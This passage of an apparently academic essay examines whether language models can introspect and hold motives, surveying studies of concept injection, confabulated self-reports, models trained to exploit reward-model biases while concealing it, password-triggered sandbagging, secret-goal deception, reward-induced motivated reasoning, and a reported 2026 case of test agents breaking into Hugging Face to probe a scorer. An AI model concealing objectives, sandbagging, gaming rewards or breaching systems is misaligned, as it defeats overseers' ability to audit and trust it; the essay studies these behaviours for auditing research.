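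Another of his experiments resembles the trick with the photographs. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word, it accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have compared the word with its own earlier activations, which most of Johansson's participants did not manage to do with their choices. But it had no way to detect that Lindsey had altered those activations.

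Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with large models that anyone can download. These models often detected that a concept had been injected but could not identify it. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. They also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. A model's claim that something unusual has happened may therefore be well founded even when its description of it is confabulated.

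*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found that injected concepts were detected at a moderate rate, with no false alarms. (Lindsey is a coauthor, so this isn't an independent check.) Detection was best when the model was writing as the assistant its developers had trained it to be. Models can also be trained specifically to report injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model that learned to do this, even for some concepts that weren't used in its training.

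Researchers have also trained *natural language autoencoders*, in which one copy of a model describes an activation in English and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is accurate. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without explaining it. You can pick out a guest as "the man with the martini" even if his glass contains water. Similarly, a description might be "the model believes someone is testing it" when the activation only represents that the prompt looks artificial.

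Researchers can partly answer this objection by changing the description and watching the model's behaviour. In one case, the description said a model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt the activation and used the difference to alter the original model, which then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. So the description had captured something that affected the choice of word. Such a test may not be able to distinguish a belief about being tested from a response to artificial wording, since altering either might change the behaviour in the same way.

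### Whether a model knows more than an observer

Lindsey's experiments put models in a state they would not normally be in. To test whether models can report on their ordinary behaviour more accurately than an observer could, we need to compare the two, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. Felix Binder and colleagues first made this comparison with language models in 2024, and argued that models can learn about themselves by introspection.

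Suppose we ask a model which of two options it would choose in each of 100 situations, and later put it in those situations. A second model, which has seen many of the first one's past choices, predicts the same 100 choices. The measure of self-knowledge is

advantage = (accuracy of self-prediction) − (accuracy of the observer)

If a model correctly predicts 70 of its own choices and an observer model also predicts 70 of them correctly, the first model's success is no evidence of introspection, because it could have relied on the same information as the observer. If the observer predicts only 55 correctly, the first model seems to have information that the observer lacks. The comparison is fair only if the observer is a capable model that has seen enough of the choices. Otherwise, any self-prediction would look impressive.

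Lindsey's main experiment includes a version of this control. He used the same prompt for all 50 injected concepts, so an observer who saw only the prompt would have named the right one about once in 50 attempts, much less often than the model did.

Even if a model has an advantage in predicting its own choices, that doesn't show how it makes the predictions. When asked what it would choose, a model can run the same calculation it would use to make the choice and report the result, as you might predict which film you would pick by imagining the posters. The prediction could then be correct even if the model couldn't report why it would make that choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku could presumably have predicted that it would answer 95 and still have given a wrong account of how it adds.

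### Defending a request that nobody made

A model can also explain itself incorrectly because its record of what it is doing is wrong. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked six models for short poems on various subjects and altered their activations so that they treated a different subject as the one requested. A model asked for a poem about a cellphone, for example, might reason about quarks. When Ou told the models to quote their instructions word for word, they gave the inserted subject in 47 of 48 combinations of model and subject. Ou could reliably score the poems of four models, and 99 per cent of those poems were about the inserted subject.

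Warnings hardly helped. Even when the prompt repeated the true subject, the models returned to it alone in only 3 per cent of cases. Ou also counted how often one model's chains of thought explained the conflict by inventing a story that the user had made a mistake or changed their mind. The model did this in 8 per cent of cases when the warning was vague, 46 per cent when it named the true subject, and 29 per cent across all warnings. In the remaining cases, the model asserted the inserted subject without explaining the conflict.

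We can explain the invented stories without supposing that the model wanted to protect its belief, although they look defensive, like the stroke patient's claim that her arm had a cold. If the model represents the request as one for a poem about quarks and then reads that the user asked for a cellphone, it can naturally make sense of both by supposing that the user is confused. More explicit warnings make the conflict plainer, so they should produce more stories whether or not the model is defending anything.

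Ou considers whether the models had only misread their instructions, in which case their reports would be faithful to what they had "read". This is hard to rule out. However, when Ou put the false subject in the prompt as ordinary text, the same kind of warning did correct it, so the inserted state was harder to correct than a plain instruction.

This result seems to conflict with Lindsey's, where models sometimes noticed an added concept. Ou suggests that the concept stood out in Lindsey's experiment because the request was intact, whereas here the request itself had changed and the model had nothing left to compare it with. Ou also used different models, which were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters) and had no special training in introspection. Nobody yet knows whether the largest models would do better.

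### How far the likeness to people goes

The paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add resemble the subpersonal processes behind seeing and speaking in several ways. The model can report the result but not the process, and outsiders can discover the process only with instruments. The stored sum for 6 and 9 also seems to be isolated in roughly Stich's sense. The model uses it in tables of costs and astronomical records as well as in plain arithmetic, much as a speaker uses a rule of grammar in every conversation. But the model did not draw on that sum when asked how it adds.

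The likeness is weaker when we ask why the process can't be reported. No amount of practice lets a person observe the disparity between her retinal images, and Stich called such states closed by nature. A model's limits depend much more on its training, since a small model can learn to report injected concepts it would otherwise miss. Some failures may be closer to Stich's blocked beliefs. Lindsey found that certain older models were reluctant to take part in his experiments, and that versions trained to avoid refusing requests did better, though some of these also reported injections that had not happened. Researchers should therefore try training a model, or removing its tendency to refuse, before they conclude that a state it can't report is inaccessible.

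Written reasoning also differs from depth perception because a model's chain of thought feeds into its answer, whereas the man at the stereoscope sees the surface as near whatever he says about it. In work that Young describes, researchers cut models' chains of thought short or put mistakes in them, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. A sentence in the chain can therefore strongly affect the calculation that follows, even if it poorly describes the calculation that produced it.

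It is also unclear whose states these are. Calling a calculation subpersonal implies that it belongs to a person, or at least to a whole system with beliefs and aims. Philosophers who do not count artificial systems as persons may say that a model has only mechanisms, and that "I carried the one" does not misdescribe anybody. They could still ask whether some of those mechanisms work as goals, because the answer does not depend on whether the model is a person.

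## Hidden objectives in language models

When Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a cosine value to fit a user's answer, the researchers could not tell whether it had a goal or only a habit of agreeing. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by training a goal into a model, so that somebody knows what the goal is. They call such a goal a hidden objective, but "hidden" is ambiguous. The objective may be hidden only from observers, because the model could report it but does not, or it may be hidden from the model too, so that the model could not report it even if nothing discouraged it.

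A model's hidden objective is like the candidate's wish for her rival's paper to be weak only if the model cannot report it. If the model could report the objective but names a different one, it is more like a liar, though the denial may be the same in both cases.

### A goal that researchers planted

In the best-known example, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the flaws of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. A *reward model* is a second model that developers often use to train an assistant. It scores the assistant's answers, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. Reward models are imperfect, so a bad answer can get a high score.

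In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with a model that anyone can download. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate or to answers that end by recommending a film. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases in its answers. Finally, they asked it about its aims in many ways and trained it to answer without disclosing them.

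Marks and colleagues had asked four teams to investigate the original model without telling them its objective. Three teams, which could search the training data and examine the model's activations, found the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended largely on access to the training data. Finding the objective that way is a little like learning of Bernheim's order from his notes. We could learn from the notes what he tried to plant in his subject's mind, but we would have to watch her behaviour to know whether he succeeded.

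The replication provides some behavioural evidence. Its documents described five biases that the researchers never rewarded the model for exploiting. Rewarding the model for exploiting the other biases made it exploit these five more often too. We would not expect this if it had only learned separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It seems to have combined what it had read about reward models with a general tendency to do whatever scores well, much as the candidate's wish combines with her belief that small samples are a weakness. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model only to imitate high-scoring answers, its behaviour did not spread in this way.

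A simpler possible explanation is that rewarding the model for some of the biases made it more likely to do everything on the list, because the documents had linked them all together. To test this, researchers could tell the model, without training it further, that reward models now give lower scores to recipes with chocolate. If the model aims at high scores, it should leave the chocolate out, but if it merely does what is on the list, it should keep adding it.

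### What later audits found

Language models now do some of the investigating. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that found the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' auditing game in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to get stuck on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from 56 models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country's interests, and trained the model not to disclose it. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent when it had the most useful tool.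 With this tool, another model wrote the openings of many texts, and the investigated model continued them outside the usual chat format.

With this tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples. An objective that arose by accident would probably not come with documents describing it, so the lower figures may better indicate what auditors would achieve in practice.

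These audits test whether an investigator can identify a behaviour, which is easier than identifying a motive. An investigator who reports that a model flatters people has succeeded, whether the flattery serves some aim or is only a habit.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams. The first team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, a behavior called *sandbagging*. The team also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. The second team had to identify the sandbagging models. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly identified all three harmless ones as sandbagging. When the rules let it train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from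 tossing a coin for each model.

Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models, just as paying people for accuracy can reduce unmotivated errors. The two sandbagging models may not have had a motive either, since a model can learn to respond to a password without gaining anything from a low score.

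### What models report about their training

Before the last stage of its training, when a user asked the replicated model why it had given a figure both as a percentage and as odds, its answer cited biases in reward models. After that stage, its answer to the same question was that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities. Someone who saw only the later answer might take it for a confabulation, but the earlier one shows that the model could give a better explanation until researchers trained it not to.

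Even the better explanation probably did not come from introspection. It cited a University of Oxford study from the invented documents, so the model may have been repeating their claims about models in general. In the same way, the man at the stereoscope can explain depth perception after reading a textbook.

The last stage of training may have taught the model to withhold its explanation or left it unable to give one. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to restore such explanations. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of models derived from the same original, then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each model describe its own behaviour. When they added the adapter to the replicated model and asked it 100 questions, it disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. It never disclosed that it was trying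 to get high scores from reward models.

The concealment training therefore seems to have blocked reports of some biases without removing the information behind them. The objective's absence from the reports is harder to interpret. The objective may have been hidden from the model itself, but the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model, so it may not have learned to describe an aim that connects many behaviours.

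The adapter also produces false reports. Models that researchers had trained to sandbag described sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of their answers, but models with a different planted behaviour also did so in 15.8 per cent of theirs. The adapter is still useful to auditors. On AuditBench, an investigator using it succeeded in 59 per cent of runs, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool tested.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, had more success with an easier problem. They instructed GPT-4.1 to pursue a secret goal while it worked on a user's task, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when these cost far more. They also told it to keep the goal confidential, and it denied having one when asked. They then trained it on 770 short exchanges in which an assistant answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully reported whether its answer had been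 right. The trained model nearly always disclosed that it had a secret goal, and almost never claimed to have one when it did not. But the goal was in its instructions, so it only had to repeat what it had read, and the result shows that the training made it more honest, not that it could introspect. The model also remained just as able to carry out its secret goals.

Models can also describe dispositions that nobody has described to them. Macar and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues, *Tell me about yourself*, which trained models only on examples of a behaviour. A model trained on insecure code could then state that the code it wrote was insecure. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) gave GPT-4.1 models training that made them behave harmfully,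 then reversed the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first training than they did before it or after the reversal.

Such reports may be accurate even if the model detects nothing about itself. If training on insecure code makes the concept of insecurity more active throughout the model, it will write insecure code and will also be more likely to write "insecure" when someone asks about its code. Macar and colleagues cite evidence that such reports sometimes appear even when training changes only one fixed list of numbers that the model adds to its activations. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result with a very small adapter. If such a small change can produce both the behaviour and the description, the two may well have a common cause.

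Models are much worse at predicting what they will do in particular situations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their behaviour in nine evaluations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The average correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the model saw the exact test questions. Answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behaviour slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28, and other models' predictions about *themselves* predicted it better still, at 0.35. Like the readers of Nisbett and Bellows's file, the models seem to have relied on a theory that an outsider could share.

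*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. The two studies may not conflict, since training can teach a narrow skill that models otherwise lack. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour. But the training also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing what it used to do.

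The models also described themselves too favourably. When a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, they gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. This would suggest a wish to look good if a person did it, but in a model it could simply be a habit left by training that rewards reassuring self-descriptions.

### How reward produces motivated reasoning

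Rewarding a model for its answers can also change how it argues. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, choices between an immediate payoff and a larger one later. In one version of the experiment, they rewarded it for recommending the immediate payoff.

For every question, the model wrote 16 responses, each containing some reasoning followed by an answer. A response scored 1 if it recommended the immediate payoff and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for bad formatting. The researchers then trained the model to write more like one of the highest-scoring responses and less like one of the lowest. The score depended on the answer, but the training also applied to the reasoning, so any argument that led to the immediate payoff became more likely, whether or not it was good.

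They repeated this for ten rounds, testing the model along the way with written principles that required the opposite choice. As training went on, the model increasingly recommended the immediate payoff anyway and reinterpreted the principles to support it. In one case, it played down a principle about long-term value, arguing that it might not need the larger payoff in a year.

The model had not seen the principles in training, and nobody had rewarded it for twisting them. A plausible explanation is that training had made one answer very likely, but the model still tended to write reasoning that connected its instructions to its answer. When the instructions supported the opposite answer, the model could only connect the two with a bad argument.

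To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also rated 50 examples. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within a point of each other in 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, they got a value of 0.80 for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

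κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is how often the raters agree, and *c* is how often they would agree by chance. If *c* were 0.5, a kappa of 0.80 would mean they agreed 90 per cent of the time. The ratings are therefore fairly consistent, but they measure how strained an argument looks, and an argument can look strained without any motive behind it.

Howe and Carroll also reversed the reward. Models rewarded for recommending safe options reinterpreted principles that called for risk, and models rewarded for recommending risky ones did the same to principles that called for safety. We would expect this from a motive, but also from a habit formed over many rounds of training with that reward. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to finish training and then change what an answer achieves.

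The models found new means by building different arguments from different principles, which is some evidence of a goal. But language models can argue from almost any premise to almost any conclusion, so this flexibility may come from their skill with language.

The study used one small model and ran each experiment once. The prompt also asked the model which answer it thought was correct before it worked through the principles, which encourages the model to justify that answer afterward. When Howe and Carroll left out this request, the model generally followed the principles more often, but in most settings it still followed them less as training went on.

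The bad arguments could mislead other models. Howe and Carroll asked an untrained copy of Llama whether answers complied with the principles. As training progressed, seeing the reasoning led it to approve more and more answers that it correctly rejected when it saw them alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake in no more than 2 of about 60 cases.

Motivated reasoning can be faithful. The patient who hoped that his blood test was wrong could accurately report every step of his thinking, and a model's chain of thought may accurately record a biased argument. In the hint experiments, by contrast, the models' explanations left out something that had influenced the answer.

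### From a misleading answer to a motive

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that wrongly tells a user there is strong evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, it may have learned from past rewards to agree with users, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would advance. To establish strategic deception, they require evidence that the model pursues an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to advance it, and gave the answer for that reason.

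In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes a system that flips one coin to determine whether it trades on inside information and another to determine whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, although nothing in the system aims to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov also names four mistakes people make when they infer too much from a model's behavior.

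| Mistake | What the researcher observes | What she wrongly infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice or reason. | It had already made that choice or had that reason. |
| Selection misattribution | The model gives a false answer. | It favoured the false answer over the true one. |
| Utility misattribution | The model favours a false answer. | It does so because misleading someone brings an advantage. |
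| Emergence misattribution | The model misleads someone when this brings an advantage. | It came up with the strategy or the goal by itself. |

One experiment illustrates deferred commitment. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model's state was too. When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten, so they can't have been reports of a choice already made. When the prompt instead specified the secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

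Researchers can wrongly attribute a false answer to the model, because the program that picks tokens may pick that answer even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. They should therefore look at the probabilities as well as the answer.

Shkolnikov tested whether a model favours a falsehood because it would mislead someone. In his story, a trading system called Alpha had traded on a secret tip, and the model, playing Alpha, had to tell a manager whether it had received inside information. In some versions the manager already knew about the tip, so a denial could not deceive her. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is good evidence that the chance to mislead affected the answer, because nothing else important had changed. But the effect depended heavily on how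 he phrased the question, and with negative phrasing it was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

Shkolnikov also told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns. If this had worked as a goal, it should have made them less inclined to conceal the tip when concealment cost money. Instead, it made them more inclined to conceal it whether or not concealment cost money, though the increase was smaller when it did. This result is tentative because his checks suggested that the models had not properly registered the payoffs.

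When he gave the models an objective and circumstances in which concealment would serve it, they favoured concealment much less than when he also told them to conceal the tip. The explicit instruction added about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. So the models did not reliably work out the means from the end, which we would expect someone pursuing a goal to do.

A goal can also come from the software around a model. Such software may call the model repeatedly, give it the results of its actions and prompt it to try again whenever it fails. The whole system then persists as if it had a goal, but it may stop persisting without that software.

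### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answer keys.

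Either motive could explain the break-in, but they predict different behaviour in other circumstances. Once the agents had the answers, they should keep examining the scoring program if they wanted to understand the scoring, but not if they wanted only the answers. METR's account implies that the agents would have had much less reason to attack if someone had explained the scoring to them beforehand.

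Shkolnikov considers the incident strong evidence that the models were capable and hard to control, but not that they were malicious or deceptive agents. He points out that their objective came from the prompt and that the surrounding software kept prompting them to continue. This is compatible with METR's conclusion, which is about what the agents were trying to do, not where the aim came from. A student whose parents tell him to pass an exam may decide for himself to find out how the examiner marks. If nobody told the agents to investigate the scoring, they also found their own means to a goal someone else had set.

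### Whether the motive belongs to the model

Shkolnikov doubts that any experiment has yet shown that a deceptive model has an objective of its own. Apart from the random choice of tokens, a model's behaviour follows from its training and prompt, so we can always trace its apparent objective to something outside it.

People might fail this test too. The candidate's upbringing and profession helped cause her wish for the post, but it is still her wish. Shkolnikov allows that even bacteria can have agency in his sense, because biological objectives organise what they do. But natural selection gave them those objectives, and it is unclear why training could not give a model objectives in the same way.

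It seems better to ask what a goal does now than where it came from. We earlier defined a motive as a state that works together with beliefs to determine which means someone uses. The replicated model comes fairly close to this standard because it exploited biases it had only read about, while a model that underperforms until it is given a password does not. Calling a goal a motive would help us predict what a model will do when circumstances change, even if, as a critic could argue, neither model has beliefs and "motive" is at best a convenient description.

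The source of a goal still matters in practice, because changing the prompt can remove a goal that came from the prompt but not one that came from training.

Even if a model's behaviour reveals a motive, the motive might belong to a character the model is portraying. When an actor playing Iago plots against Othello, the plot is Iago's, and the actor may only want to perform well. The models in AuditBench are also trained and prompted to act as a character, "PRISM-4", a fictitious model from a fictitious company.

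Shkolnikov tried to separate the two by telling models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that they would receive a separate score for their own performance. When he made the score conflict with Alpha's gains, both affected the answers, but the score had more influence. He treats this result as exploratory. He also supplied both goals himself, and the "you" in the prompt may just be another character.

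Marks and colleagues' original model offers some evidence that concealment can belong mainly to a character the model plays. When it was not writing as the assistant, it revealed information about reward models in 1.2 per cent of samples where it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4 per cent where it continued a third-person passage about the assistant. The network therefore contained information that the assistant withheld. In the replication, however, the concealment spread to these other ways of writing, and the rates fell almost to zero.

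The comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor has wishes of his own outside the play, and it is unclear whether a network has any aims apart from those of the characters it portrays. Researchers could look for such aims by having a model play many different characters and checking for goals that affect what all of them do. A goal that belongs to only one character should disappear when the model plays another.
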